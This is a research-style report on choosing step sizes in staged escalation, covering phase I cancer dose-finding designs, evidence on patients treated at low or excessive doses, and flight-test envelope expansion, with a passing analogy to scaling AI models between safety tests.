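# The Cost of Small Escalation Steps in Drug Development and Flight Testing

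## Staged escalation and the arithmetic of step size

Staged escalation means testing something dangerous by starting at a level believed to be safe and going higher only if nothing goes badly wrong. Cancer researchers use it to find how much of a new drug patients can tolerate, and flight-test teams use it to find how fast, how high and how hard a new aircraft can fly. Developers of large AI systems face a similar decision when they choose how far to scale up a model between rounds of safety testing. All of them must choose a step size, the ratio or difference between one tested level and the next.

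Small steps limit the harm any one step can do, but they take more time and money because every level needs its own tests. In cancer trials, they also leave the earliest patients on subtherapeutic doses, which are too low to be likely to help. How bad this tradeoff gets depends mostly on how far the limit lies above the starting point, how much each step raises the level, how many patients or flights each level requires, and how long the wait is between levels.

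### How a phase I cancer trial works

A phase I trial is often a new drug's first test in humans. Jaki, Clive and Weir (2013), in *Principles of dose finding studies in cancer*, describe the usual participants as late-stage patients for whom other therapies have failed. Researchers use the trial to pick a dose for phase II, in which they look for evidence that the drug works. With cytotoxic drugs (the older kind of chemotherapy, which kills cells), they commonly assume that benefit rises with toxicity, so they look for the highest dose that patients can safely take and mainly count side effects.

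The starting dose comes from animal studies. *Accelerated Titration Designs for Phase I Clinical Trials in Oncology* (Simon, Freidlin and colleagues, 1997) gives the customary dose as one tenth of the LD10, the dose that kills 10% of the animals, in the most sensitive species tested. For example, *Clinical aspects of a phase I trial of 5,6-dimethylxanthenone-4-acetic acid (DMXAA)* reports a starting dose of 6 mg per square metre of body surface, a tenth of the LD10 in mice. The custom has since shifted slightly. *S9 Nonclinical Evaluation for Anticancer Pharmaceuticals* (2010), from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), describes a common starting dose as one tenth of the dose that is severely toxic, rather than lethal, to 10% of rodents. Where a non-rodent species is the better guide, the figure is one sixth of the highest dose that did not cause severe toxicity. *S9* also says the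 starting dose should be reasonably safe and should already have some pharmacological effect, two aims that conflict because lowering the dose for safety makes an effect less likely.

Investigators treat patients in cohorts, groups that receive one dose level before the next level opens. They watch each cohort for dose-limiting toxicity (DLT), a side effect that the trial defines as severe enough to count against further escalation. According to *Phase I clinical trial designs in oncology* (Li, Zhou and Yan, 2024), this usually means an adverse event of grade 3 or higher on a standard scale from 1 (mild) to 5 (death). Trials adjust the definition to the drug. In the DMXAA trial, grade 2 damage to the nervous system counted as a DLT, while hair loss and nausea did not count at all.

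The maximum tolerated dose (MTD) is the highest dose at which the rate of dose-limiting toxicity (DLT) stays below a set limit. Simon and colleagues put the limit at 33%, and *Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs* gives the usual target as about 20 to 33%. These are high rates of serious side effects by the standards of most medicine, and they are acceptable only because these patients have a fatal disease and few other options.

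To find the MTD, most trials follow the 3+3 design, whose earliest source Jaki and colleagues trace to a pharmacology course held in Brussels in 1972. The rule goes like this:

- Treat three patients at the current dose and observe them for one course of treatment.
- If none of the three has a DLT, treat three new patients at the next dose up.
- If one of the three has a DLT, treat three more at the same dose. If none of the extra three has one (so one in six overall), go up.
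- If two or more patients at a dose have a DLT, stop going up. The dose has exceeded the MTD.
- Go down one level and treat three more patients there, unless six have already had that dose. If no more than one in six has a DLT, that dose is the MTD.

Conventional rules usually do not allow intrapatient escalation, which means raising the dose of someone already in the trial. The first patients to enrol therefore stay at the lowest dose, even if they tolerate the first course well.

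The attraction of the 3+3 design is that a doctor can run it without a statistician. Li and colleagues found that about 74% of the oncology trials they reviewed from 2020 to 2022 still used it. Its weakness is how little three patients can show. If one in three has a DLT, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 0.8% to 90.6%, as Jaki and colleagues point out, and two in six only narrows it to between 4.3% and 77.7%. One can also work out from the rule how often it gives the wrong answer. A dose that causes DLT in half of all patients still passes about 17% of the time, and a dose that causes it in 20%, which most trials would accept, fails about 29% of the time. (Those two percentages are the text's own arithmetic.)

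The 3+3 design determines when to raise the dose, and many trials use the modified Fibonacci series to decide by how much. In the real Fibonacci sequence, each number is the sum of the two before it (1, 2, 3, 5, 8), so the increase from one number to the next settles near 60%. In the version used in cancer trials, the first increase is 100%, followed by 67%, 50% and 40%, and every later increase is 33%. The aim is to use large increases while the dose is probably far below the limit and smaller ones as it gets closer.

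Penel and Kramar (2012), in *What does a modified-Fibonacci dose-escalation actually correspond to?*, examined 81 trials that claimed to follow the modified Fibonacci series. The median increases were close to or slightly below those in the series, but 13 trials had at least one increase well above it, in some cases by more than half. The series itself also varies between authors. Penel and Kramar's version goes from 50% to 33% without the 40% step. They concluded that researchers should drop the term and list their doses.

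### Envelope, test points and build-up

An aircraft's flight envelope is the range of speed, altitude, weight and load (the force on the structure during a manoeuvre) within which it is cleared to fly. A new design starts with a small cleared region in the middle, and the test team extends it outward in a process called envelope expansion.

Flight testers work one test point at a time, each a planned flight condition and manoeuvre at which they take data. *Test Point Flow*, a guide for flight testers, calls the test point the smallest unit of flight test and splits it into three parts. In the setup, the crew gets the aircraft to the right place and state. The procedure is the manoeuvre that produces the data, and the recovery brings the aircraft safely back to normal flight. A single number in the final report may therefore have taken several minutes of flying, and more if the pilot missed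 the condition and had to try again.

Build-up means ordering the test points so that each is only slightly more hazardous than the last. Flight testers regard this as the bare minimum. The Flight Test Safety Committee's *Flight Test Operational Guidance* (2017) urges professionals to take pride in the risk reduction they do beyond logical, incremental sequencing. *Aircraft Certification Service Flight Test Risk Management* (2021), an order from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, uses build-up as the standard example of a measure that lowers the probability of a hazard, and a spin parachute as an example of one that makes the consequences less severe once the hazard has occurred.

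Build-up is more than a slow approach to danger because engineers use the results so far to predict how the aircraft will behave at the next test point. Hashii and Thompson's *Best Practices for Training the Structures Flight Test Engineer* describes them doing this in a control room, using measurements sent down from the aircraft during the flight. If the prediction holds, the next step checks something the team already partly knows. The paper also mentions planned "stop and consider" points, for instance after the aircraft has flown to 80% of its design load and before it goes to 100%. The step from 80% to 100% is a 25% increase, smaller than any in the modified Fibonacci series.

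A higher dose of a drug is nearly always more dangerous than a lower one, but a flight test varies several quantities at once, and a low value is not reliably safe. Jespersen (2021), in *Deconstructing Myths about the Build-up Approach*, examines a typical test plan that moves from low to high load, small to large control inputs and low to high airspeed, and shows how each part can go wrong. In the T-6B trainer, a full roll with a small sideways stick input is so slow that the nose drops badly while the aircraft is upside down, leaving the pilot in a steep dive, so a larger input is safer. In the T-38C jet, ordinary throttle movements at high altitude and low speed can put out an engine, so it may be better to start fast. Jespersen advises revisiting the planned order as the team learns. The step counts that follow are therefore useful only to the extent that testers know which direction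 is more dangerous.

### What a step costs

Suppose the limit lies R times above the starting level, and each step multiplies the level by s. After n steps the level is s to the power n. It reaches the limit when that number equals R, which happens after

n = ln R / ln s

steps, rounded up to a whole number. (Flight testers often step by a fixed difference, such as so many knots of airspeed. In that case n is just the distance to the limit divided by the step.) Each level needs its own patients or flights and its own waiting time, so the total cost is roughly n times the cost of a level. And because nobody knows where the limit is until someone crosses it, the last step can overshoot it by up to a factor of s.

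The following hypothetical example, calculated for this report, uses R = 20, which is a realistic value. Simon and colleagues fitted a statistical model to 20 phase I trials of nine drugs. Their published estimates imply that in the median trial, the average patient had an even chance of DLT at about 27 times the starting dose. The MTD would be somewhat lower because it is set at a lower probability of DLT.

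The table is based on the assumption that each level takes three patients and three weeks, about one course of treatment on a common schedule, and that no cohort needs its three extra patients. The patient and week columns give totals for all levels below the final one, which is the first to reach or pass the limit.

| Step rule | Escalations | Patients below final level | Weeks below final level | Final level (start = 1) |
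|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% each time | 9 | 27 | 27 | 20.7 |
| Modified Fibonacci | 8 | 24 | 24 | about 22 |
| Doubling | 5 | 15 | 15 | 32 |
| Doubling, one patient per level | 5 | 5 | 15 | 32 |

The modified Fibonacci series is barely faster than plain 40% steps if the limit is far above the starting dose. It reaches seven times the starting dose in four escalations but needs another four to triple that dose, so most of the saving from the big first step disappears. The series does better if the limit is close. At R = 5 it needs three escalations, while 40% steps need five.

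Doubling saves 12 patients and 12 weeks compared with 40% steps, but it overshoots the limit by more, as the last column shows. The fifth doubling takes the dose from 16 to 32 when the limit is 20, so the final cohort gets 1.6 times the limit. If the limit had been just above 16, that cohort would have received almost twice the limit. With 40% steps, no cohort can receive more than 1.4 times the limit.

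The formula also shows that avoiding very small steps eliminates many more escalations than making large steps even larger. Going from 40% steps to 20% steps nearly doubles the number of escalations, from 9 to 17, and 10% steps would need 32. Tripling the dose each time would need three escalations, compared with five for doubling, and a tenfold increase each time would still need two, at a far greater risk to the people on the last one.

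A cautious starting dose also adds dose levels. Each extra factor of ten between the starting dose and the limit adds about seven steps of 40%, or a little over three doublings. With three patients per level, the 40% steps put around 20 more people on low doses.

Smaller steps locate the limit more exactly up to a point, since the last tolerated level can fall short of the true limit by as much as a factor of s. But patients differ a lot in how they absorb a drug and how they react to it from day to day, and Simon and colleagues think it is usually unrealistic to estimate the dose for a given effect more closely than to within about 40%. In the R = 20 example, the doubling scheme gets slightly closer to the limit than the 40% scheme, but only because of where the levels happen to fall. Its last level below the limit is 16, compared with 14.8 for the 40% scheme.

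### The warning gap

The right step size also depends on what the testers can see on the way up. The number of steps between the first sign of trouble and serious harm matters most here. Neither field has a standard name for this number, so this report calls it the warning gap.

Say the first mild signs appear at level a and serious harm begins at level b. The warning gap is then ln(b/a) / ln s. If it is one or more, at least one tested level must fall between a and b, and the testers get a warning before anyone is badly hurt. If it is less than one, the programme may step clean over the warning. When nobody knows in advance where a lies, the gap is then roughly the chance of getting any warning at all. For example, if serious harm begins at 1.4 times the dose that causes the first mild signs, steps of 40% will just catch the signs, while doubling will miss them about half the time. (This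 treats both thresholds as sharp, which they are not, and it assumes that somebody in the cohort actually shows the sign.)

A large step carries little risk where mild signs appear well before serious harm, because testers can move quickly through the part of the range that produces no effects and slow down at the first signs. Where the signs and the harm are close together, a step of the same size is dangerous, and careful monitoring won't help because there is nothing to detect until it is too late.

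How wide is the gap for real drugs? The estimates by Simon and colleagues give a fair idea. For each of their 20 trials they report the distance, in steps of 40%, from the starting dose to moderate (grade 2) toxicity, from there to DLT, and from DLT to grade 4, which they class as unacceptable. Seven trials had no grade 4 toxicity at all, so their last distance means little. In the other 13, the median distance from moderate to unacceptable toxicity works out at 3.3 steps, or about a tripling of the dose. But the spread is enormous:

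- In one trial of fostriecin the distance was about eight steps, a factor of 15 in dose.
- In one trial of 9-aminocamptothecin it was less than one step. Moderate toxicity became an even chance for the average patient at about 8.6 times the starting dose, and grade 4 toxicity at only a third more than that.
- In five of the 13 trials the whole distance was shorter than a single doubling.

In the 9-aminocamptothecin trial, the first six or so dose steps produced no clear sign of toxicity, which would tempt anyone to escalate faster. But the dose that produced the first clear sign was only slightly below the one that produced the worst outcome.

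Simon and colleagues also simulated each trial under three faster designs. These were versions of accelerated titration, which starts with one patient per dose level and returns to ordinary cohorts at the first signs of toxicity. In 12 of the 20 trials, two of the three designs added at most one expected case of grade 4 toxicity. In three trials they added more than three, and those trials had the shortest warning gaps in the published estimates. These results come from a fitted model and so partly reflect its assumptions, but they do show that faster escalation adds little severe toxicity with most drugs and much more with a few.

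The FDA advises sponsors to consider smaller dose increases than usual, raising the dose by a fraction instead of doubling it, when severe toxicity in animals rises steeply with dose or when no marker appears before severe toxicity. In both situations, there is little warning before a dose becomes dangerous. The advice depends on animal studies revealing the problem in advance, and they may not.

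A trial can also build the warning into its rules by tying a decision to a milder version of the dose-limiting harm. In the DMXAA trial, a fall in neutrophils (a kind of white blood cell) below 0.5 billion per litre counted as dose-limiting, but a fall below 1.0 billion was enough for the investigators to add three more patients at that dose.

In some flight tests, the gap between the first sign of trouble and damage is smaller. Van Nunen and Plazzoli note in *Aeroelastic Flight Test Techniques and Instrumentation* that flutter, a structural instability, damages the aircraft when it occurs, so testers want to find its boundary without crossing it. Better measurement can widen the gap. A sensor can pick up a change in the structure's response well before the pilot could feel it, and so at a lower speed, while the speed at which damage occurs stays the same. The team may then be able to justify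 a larger step.

Variation between patients makes all of this less certain. In one of the trials that Simon and colleagues modelled, a trial of piroxantrone, the standard deviation in patients' sensitivity was equivalent to about three steps of 40%. A gap of five steps for the average patient is much less reassuring when one person's threshold can easily be three steps below another's. A sensitive patient may have a severe reaction at a dose where the previous cohort noticed nothing.

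### Step size, repeats and waiting

There are at least three ways to speed up an escalation programme: take larger steps, use fewer subjects or repeats at each step, or wait less between steps. Each saves something different and gives up a different protection, though people who want to move faster often talk as if there were only one choice to make.

A larger step means fewer levels to test, which saves everything those extra levels would have required. But it can also lead to a larger overshoot, and it is more likely to skip the levels where warning signs would appear.

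Using fewer subjects per level puts fewer people on low doses, but it may not save time. Simon and colleagues point out that when eligible patients are plentiful, enrolling three takes little longer than enrolling one, so the number of levels determines how long the trial lasts. A smaller cohort shortens the trial much only when patients are scarce. In the last two rows of the table, which assume plentiful patients, going from three patients per level to one cuts exposure from 15 people to 5, but the trial still takes 15 weeks. Smaller cohorts are also more likely to miss an uncommon warning sign, which makes a wide warning gap less useful. If a mild side effect occurs in one patient in five, a cohort of three has about a 49% chance of including at least one case, compared with 20% for a single patient.

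In flight testing, the equivalent of cohort size is the number of repeats, and more repeats are not always safer. Hashii and Thompson explain that pilots often have to repeat a manoeuvre because they were off the planned condition or had the controls in the wrong position. Each attempt could overload the structure, and a long run of attempts tires and frustrates the pilot, which raises the risk further. They recommend simulator practice and a small group of pilots who specialise in this kind of test. These measures reduce both cost and risk, which changing the step size rarely does.

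A shorter wait between steps saves calendar time without changing the number of patients or flights, but it misses harm that appears late. The usual wait of one course of treatment is long enough to reveal acute toxicity, but some drugs cause cumulative damage over several courses. Only three of the 20 trials that Simon and colleagues modelled showed substantial cumulative toxicity, so one course was a reasonable wait for most of those drugs. For the other three, observing patients for only the first course would have made each dose look safer than it was, however small the steps.

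## Cancer patients treated at low doses

Critics of small dose steps argue that the steps harm the patients they are meant to protect. People who join phase I cancer trials are seriously ill, and most hope the drug will help them. The early cohorts get doses too low to treat their cancer effectively. If benefit rises with dose, these patients are less likely to benefit than they would be at higher doses, and smaller steps mean that more patients get low doses.

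Simon and colleagues made a similar argument when they proposed accelerated titration, but they conceded that most phase I patients would not have benefited even at the maximum tolerated dose (MTD). A lower dose could only reduce whatever chance they had. The strength of the complaint therefore depends on how many patients get low doses, how good their chances would have been at a higher dose, and how steeply those chances fall as the dose falls.

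### Who gets a low dose

Phase I patients have little time to spare. Chihara, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Early drug development in solid tumours*, analysed the records of 13,847 people in 465 phase I trials that the US National Cancer Institute sponsored between 2000 and 2019. Of these patients, 1,111 (8%) died during trial treatment. Investigators thought the treatment may have caused 93 of the deaths, and most of the others were from the cancer itself. Among patients whose general condition was poor, 27% died during treatment. Three weeks on a useless dose is a real loss to a patient in that condition, who may never be well enough to join another trial.

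Estimates of how many patients get low doses depend on what counts as low. *Efficiency of New Dose Escalation Designs in Dose-Finding Phase I Trials* (Le Tourneau, Gan and colleagues, 2012) covered 84 first-in-human trials of targeted drugs, which act on specific molecules a cancer depends on. The average trial had 42 patients, of whom 20 got less than the maximum tolerated dose (MTD) and 9 got more. But the 20 include patients just below the MTD. With steps of 40%, the last level before the MTD is 71% of it, and a drug may work nearly as well there.

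*Relationship Between Response and Dose in Published, Contemporary Phase I Oncology Trials* (Hazim, Mills and colleagues, 2020) used a finer scale. It compared each patient's dose with the recommended phase II dose, which investigators choose for the next trial and which is usually the MTD or the level just below it. Of 2,506 patients in trials published from late 2015 to late 2018, 20% received no more than 40% of the recommended dose, and another 22% received between 41% and 80%. *Clinical benefit in Phase-I trials of novel molecularly targeted agents* (Postel-Vinay, Arkenau and colleagues, 2009) had earlier found a similar share among 135 patients at the Royal Marsden hospital in Britain, where 21% received a third of the MTD or less. So about one patient in five gets a clearly low dose, considerably fewer than the half that Le Tourneau's averages might suggest.

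### What patients could have gained

Researchers usually measure benefit in these trials by the response rate, the share of patients whose tumours disappear or shrink by a set amount. A response is often brief and does not always mean a longer life. In *Response rates, duration of response, and dose response effects*, Von Hoff and Turner (1991) collected 228 phase I trials from 1970 to 1983, with 7,960 patients. They counted 507 responses, a rate of 6%. Partial responses lasted a median of three months, and complete responses lasted a median of six.

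The complaint about low doses mainly concerns people in first trials of single drugs, and their odds of a response seem to have changed little since the 1970s. Later reviews report higher average response rates, but those averages include many trials that combine a new drug with one that already works. Horstmann, McCabe and colleagues (2005), in *Risks and benefits of phase 1 oncology trials, 1991 through 2002*, reviewed 460 trials and found a response rate of 10.6%. The rate was 17.8% in trials with at least one approved cancer drug and 4.4% in "classic" trials of a single new chemotherapy drug. Chihara and colleagues found that the overall rate rose from 9.6% in 2000–05 to 18% in 2013–19, but their rates were 15.8% for combinations and 3.5% for single drugs.

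Even the 18% may be too high. A third of the patients in Chihara's data had no response assessment, perhaps because some became too ill for one. If none of them responded, the rate for the whole period would fall from 12.2% to 8.2%.

Fewer patients die from treatment than respond to it. Horstmann and colleagues put the rate of treatment-related death at 0.49%, and Chihara and colleagues put it at 0.7%, with no clear change over two decades and no difference between single drugs and combinations. Severe side effects are much more common. Of the 3,465 patients for whom Horstmann and colleagues had individual data, 14.3% had at least one grade 4 side effect.

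A rough calculation shows how much benefit patients could lose to low doses in an average trial. Such a trial has 42 patients, 20 of them treated below the MTD, and a response rate of 4.4%, or about 1.8 responses. In the extreme case where doses below the MTD never work, all the responses come from the other 22 patients, at a rate of about 8%. At that rate, the 20 low-dose patients would have had about 1.7 responses if they had received the MTD, and most of those would have lasted only a few months.

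Response rates vary widely around the average, though. In Von Hoff and Turner's data, the rate was 31% in 1970 and 2% in 1974. The published trials in 1970 covered only two drugs, and one of them was doxorubicin, which is still a standard chemotherapy drug. Drugs that later reached the market had a median of six responses in phase I, while drugs that did not had a median of one. Most of the benefit that patients can lose to low doses is therefore in trials of the few drugs that work, and nobody knows which drugs those are when the first cohort enrols.

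### Does benefit rise with dose?

With older chemotherapy, small escalation steps probably expose more patients to doses that are unlikely to help them. Von Hoff and Turner found that most responses occurred at 80–120% of the recommended dose, although a few occurred at only 3–5% of it. They concluded that trials needed faster escalation.

A count of responses at each dose can mislead, because it may only reflect how many patients received that dose. If half of all patients received doses close to the recommended one, half of the responses would occur there even if dose made no difference. Von Hoff and Turner do not report how many patients received each dose, but their figures for stable disease, meaning cancer that neither shrank nor grew much, offer a partial check. If responses peaked near the recommended dose only because more patients were treated there, stable disease should have peaked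 there too, but it did not. The median dose for patients with stable disease was 49% of the recommended dose, compared with 84% for partial responses and 100% for complete ones.

García, Olmos and colleagues (2014) found in *Dose-response relationship in phase I clinical trials* that patients on higher doses of chemotherapy lived longer.

Targeted drugs may behave differently. Once a drug has blocked nearly all of its target, a higher dose can add side effects but not much benefit. Pharmacologists often describe this with the formula

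effect = maximum effect × D / (D + D50)

where D is the dose and D50 is the dose that gives half the maximum effect. Suppose the MTD is nine times D50. A patient on 40% of the MTD then gets 87% of the effect that the MTD would give. If the MTD is only equal to D50, the same patient gets 57%. At 1% of the MTD the figures are 9% and 2%. So the levelling-off helps patients who are a few steps below the MTD, but it does very little for those at the bottom.

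Jain, Lee and colleagues (2010), in *Phase I oncology studies*, checked whether low doses of targeted drugs had hurt patients. They studied 683 patients from 24 consecutive trials at MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas, nearly all on targeted drugs, and compared those who got up to 25% of the maximum tolerated dose (MTD) with those who got more. The low-dose group did at least as well on response, survival and time until the cancer grew. After three months, 32.9% of the low-dose group were still on treatment, compared with 25.2% of those on 75–100% of the MTD, though this difference could be due to chance (P = 0.08).

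I'd put less weight on this result than its wide use in the debate suggests.

Most phase I drugs do very little, and if a drug does nothing at any dose, patients on low doses will fare no worse than those on higher doses. The study by Jain and colleagues was also too small to rule out a difference that would matter. If 5% of patients responded at full dose and 2.5% at a low dose, researchers would need about 900 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and the study had 683 in total. Time on treatment is a doubtful measure of benefit too, since patients on high doses may stop because of side effects.

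Hazim and colleagues had more patients, and they did find a difference. The table shows the share of patients who responded at each dose.

| Dose as share of recommended dose | All drugs | Small-molecule targeted drugs | Targeted antibodies | Immunotherapy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% or less | 12% | 21% | 5% | 19% |
| 41–80% | 17% | 23% | 13% | 19% |
| 81–120% | 23% | 24% | 23% | 23% |
| Over 120% | 29% | 34% | 15% | 40% (2 of 5 patients) |

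The first column seems to support the complaint, but part of the rise may come from the way trials grow. When a drug starts to work, investigators often add patients at the recommended dose, so a larger share of the patients at that dose are on effective drugs. For example, one drug might shrink tumours in 40% of patients at any dose and another in none. If each trial gives low doses to 10 people, and the recommended dose goes to 40 people in the successful trial and 10 in the other, the combined response rate is 20% at low doses and 32% at the recommended dose, even though dose made no difference. Hazim and colleagues think trials of successful drugs grew in this way. Across all 175 trials in their review, the pooled response rate was almost three times that of the median trial.

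The other columns suggest that "targeted drugs" is too broad a category. Small-molecule drugs, which are mostly pills, did almost as well at 40% of the recommended dose or less as at the full dose. Antibodies did much worse at those low doses. If the low-dose patients had responded at the same rate as patients on about the recommended dose of the same kind of drug, there would have been roughly 50 more responses, about three quarters of them in patients on antibodies. One possible reason is that the lowest band covers everything from 40% of the recommended dose down to a tiny fraction of it, and antibody trials may start lower in that range.

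Daiichi Sankyo's early results for DS-1062a, an antibody that carries a chemotherapy drug into cancer cells, show how steeply response rates can rise with dose. None of the 15 lung cancer patients with usable scans at the three lowest doses responded, and all four patients at the lowest dose got worse. At the four higher doses, 7 of 19 responded, though the company counted some responses seen on only one scan. The patients in the first cohorts therefore got too little of a drug that could shrink tumours like theirs.

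In two studies of targeted drugs, patients did best in the middle of the dose range. García and colleagues found the longest survival at 40–80% of the MTD. Postel-Vinay and colleagues found that after three months, the cancer had not grown in 21% of patients given up to a third of the MTD, 50% of those given between a third and about two thirds, and 31% of those given more. The groups were small, with only 22 patients in the middle one, and the differences could easily be due to chance. Still, the pattern fits the formula above, with too little effect at low doses and little extra benefit at high ones.

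None of these studies assigned patients to doses at random. Patients in later cohorts may have differed from those in earlier ones, and the investigators knew more about each drug by then. The evidence is good enough to conclude that low doses sometimes matter, but not to estimate reliably how much they matter for a particular drug.

### Why some trials now start even lower

Starting doses for drugs that activate the immune system fell sharply after a trial in London in March 2006. The trial tested TGN1412, an antibody that activated T cells, a kind of immune cell. Six healthy men received it, one shortly after another, and all six soon had a severe immune reaction that led to organ failure. They survived with intensive care. They had received 0.1 mg per kilogram of body weight, one five-hundredth of a dose that monkeys had tolerated.

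Smaller steps would not have helped, because the harm came at the first dose. That dose was based on animal studies and was too high, because human T cells reacted to the drug in a way that the monkeys' cells did not.

Regulators responded by promoting another way to choose the first dose, based on the minimum anticipated biological effect level (MABEL), the lowest dose expected to have any effect in humans. Developers estimate it largely from tests on human cells. European regulators recommended the approach for high-risk drugs in 2007, and the FDA's *S9* guidance advises developers to consider it for cancer drugs that activate the immune system.

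Starting at a lower dose adds dose levels, sometimes many. When another company resumed testing of the TGN1412 antibody under a new name, it started at a thousandth of the 2006 dose. Returning to that dose would take about 20 increases of 40%. With three patients and three weeks per level, that means 60 people and more than a year. In a cancer trial, many of those people would receive doses that the designers had chosen because they expected almost no effect.

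But higher starting doses can be dangerous. In 2017, FDA scientists led by Haleh Saber reviewed 17 CD3 bispecifics, antibodies that bring T cells into contact with cancer cells. They calculated the starting dose that each of several methods would have given and compared it with the doses patients later tolerated. Methods based on animal toxicity, or on how much of the target the drug would occupy, gave starting doses close to or above the MTD. A starting dose corresponding to 10–30% of a drug's maximum activity in laboratory tests was acceptable, and so was one corresponding to 50% for all but one drug.

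The choice of starting dose within that range greatly affects the length of a trial. Under the formula above, the dose that gives 50% of the maximum effect is nine times the dose that gives 10%, so starting at the higher dose would save six or seven 40% steps. But the exception in Saber's review shows the risk of doing this for every drug.

### Healthy volunteers

The complaint about low doses does not apply to healthy volunteers, who lose nothing medically by getting a low dose because they have no disease to treat.

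In January 2016, a volunteer died in Rennes, France, in a trial of BIA 10-2474, an experimental drug that blocks an enzyme in the nervous system. Earlier groups had taken 2.5, 5, 10 and 20 mg a day. The next group of six took 50 mg a day, an increase of 150% after three increases of 100%. The volunteer who died fell ill on the fifth day of dosing. The other five received another dose the next morning, and four of them developed neurological symptoms.

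A French expert committee criticised the last dose increase and concluded that the doses were already well above what would block the enzyme completely. It is not known whether a 40 mg group would have been safe. Other volunteers had taken single doses of up to 100 mg without serious harm, so the damage probably built up over several days. Waiting longer between groups or stopping at the first illness might therefore have done more to prevent harm than a smaller increase. In a cancer trial, the larger increase might have given some patients a better chance of treatment, but it offered no such benefit to anyone in this trial.

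### Patients on too much drug

Many cancer specialists now worry about the opposite problem, that escalating to the MTD leaves patients on more drug than they need. Targeted drugs made up 82.8% of the cancer drugs the FDA approved between 1998 and 2022, according to *Dose Optimization of Targeted Therapies for Oncologic Indications*, yet developers still largely choose doses as they did for chemotherapy. If the benefit levels off well below the MTD, future patients get more side effects with little or no added benefit. In *More may not be better*, Bernards (2023) argues that new trial designs could give patients similar results with fewer side effects and reduce the cost of care.

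Some approved drugs do seem to work at much lower doses:

- Ibrutinib, a leukaemia drug, has a recommended dose of 420 mg a day. *Determining drug dose in the era of targeted therapies* describes a pilot study in which patients went down to 280 mg and then 140 mg over three 28-day cycles. The drug blocked its target about equally well at all three doses.
- Abiraterone, a prostate cancer drug, has an approved dose of 1,000 mg, which patients take without food. *Clinical research in oncology* describes a randomised trial in 72 men in which a quarter of that dose, taken with food, had similar effects.

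Phase I trials can also make a high dose seem more tolerable than it is, because investigators mainly monitor patients during the first course of a drug they may take for months or years. *Are Doses and Schedules of Small-Molecule Targeted Anticancer Drugs* (2016) reports that investigators recommended a dose below the MTD for a quarter of the drugs it covers, based on blood levels and effects on the body. In the later trials that supported approval, the rate of dose changes was 32% for those drugs and 50% for the rest.

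In 2021, the FDA launched Project Optimus to change how developers choose doses for cancer drugs. In its final guidance, from August 2024, the agency advises developers to compare several doses before applying for approval, preferably in a randomised trial. The trial does not have to be large enough to prove that one dose is better than another.

The phase I trial of sotorasib, a lung cancer drug, went up to 960 mg a day without finding a maximum tolerated dose, and the developer, Amgen, chose that highest dose. When the FDA approved the drug in 2021, it required a comparison with 240 mg. In 209 patients, about 33% responded at 960 mg and 25% at 240 mg, while the median time until the cancer grew or the patient died was almost the same. The higher dose caused more side effects. The FDA left the dose at 960 mg. A trial would need about 500 patients per group, roughly five times as many as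 Amgen had, for an 80% chance of detecting a difference in response of that size. People who favour either dose can therefore find support in the result.

Backfilling lets investigators learn much more about lower doses without necessarily slowing the escalation. While they wait to see how a new cohort does, they enroll other patients at lower doses that earlier cohorts have already tolerated. If none of three patients at a dose responds, the true response rate could still be as high as 63% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). If none of 12 does, the limit falls to 22%.

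Backfilling deliberately adds patients at lower doses. Whether this undertreats them depends on which levels the investigators fill. With DS-1062a, patients added at the fourth or fifth level would have received a dose at which tumours had already shrunk, while those added at the first would have received a dose at which every patient had got worse. Investigators can avoid adding patients at such an ineffective dose by opening a level to them only after seeing a response there or a clear effect on the drug's target.

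The two complaints are compatible because they concern different parts of the dose range. A trial can treat too many patients at doses too low to help them, then keep raising the dose after the benefit has levelled off. Larger steps at low doses would help with the first problem but not the second, which can be solved only by measuring benefit as well as harm.

### When "undertreated" is a fair description

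The word fits best when a drug works, the patient's dose was far below the useful range, and a higher dose would have been a reasonable choice at the time. The first patients on DS-1062a clearly meet the first two conditions. Whether they meet the third depends on what the animal and laboratory studies had shown, because no person had taken the drug before.

Based on figures from Hazim and colleagues, most patients treated a step or two below the maximum tolerated dose (MTD) of a small-molecule targeted drug lost little or no chance of a response, and they probably had fewer side effects. With chemotherapy, being the same distance below the MTD is more likely to have reduced patients' chance of a response.

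A trial design that keeps patients on very low doses for longer than safety requires is unfair to all of them when they join, even though only a few will turn out to have lost anything. Patients whose drug doesn't work at any dose miss no benefit by getting a low one, but neither they nor the investigators can know that at the start.

A low dose can also be the best that anyone can responsibly offer. A patient given a thousandth of the 2006 dose of a drug like TGN1412 would have had almost no chance of benefit, but starting at the full dose could have put that patient in intensive care.

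## How accelerated titration works

Accelerated titration is meant to cut the number of patients on very low doses without giving up caution near the maximum tolerated dose (MTD). It starts with one patient per dose level and lets investigators raise the dose of any patient who tolerates the drug.

The designs that Simon and colleagues published in 1997 combined two earlier proposals. Storer had proposed dose levels with one patient each in 1989. Sheiner and co-workers had argued for raising doses within patients, but for diseases that stay stable for a while, which advanced cancer often does not. Simon and colleagues tested the combined designs in simulated trials.

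### The four designs

The rules depend on each patient's worst side effect in each course of treatment. Simon and colleagues sorted side effects into four bands: none or mild (grades 0 and 1), moderate (grade 2), dose-limiting (grade 3) and unacceptable (grades 4 and 5). They combined grades 0 and 1 because it is hard to tell whether the drug or the cancer caused a mild abnormality.

They compared four designs:

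- Design 1 is the 3+3 design with steps of 40%, and patients' own doses never go up.
- Design 2 also uses 40% steps but starts with one patient per level. This accelerated phase ends at the first dose-limiting toxicity (DLT) or the second grade 2 side effect, counting only patients' first courses.
- Design 3 is the same as design 2, except that the accelerated phase uses double steps. Two 40% steps multiply the dose by 1.96, which is almost a doubling.
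- Design 4 is the same as design 3, except that side effects in any course count towards ending the accelerated phase.

When the accelerated phase ends, investigators add two patients at the dose that ended it to make a normal cohort of three. After that, they enrol new patients by the rules of design 1, using single dose steps of 40%.

Simon and colleagues waited for a second grade 2 side effect because these patients are very ill, and one moderate problem may have nothing to do with the drug. But this means investigators may double the dose once more even when the drug did cause the first side effect. *Accelerated Titration Designs* (Dancey, Freidlin and Rubinstein, 2006) includes a safeguard against this in design 4. After the first grade 2 side effect, the accelerated phase continues only if two other patients have taken that dose or a higher one without a similar problem.

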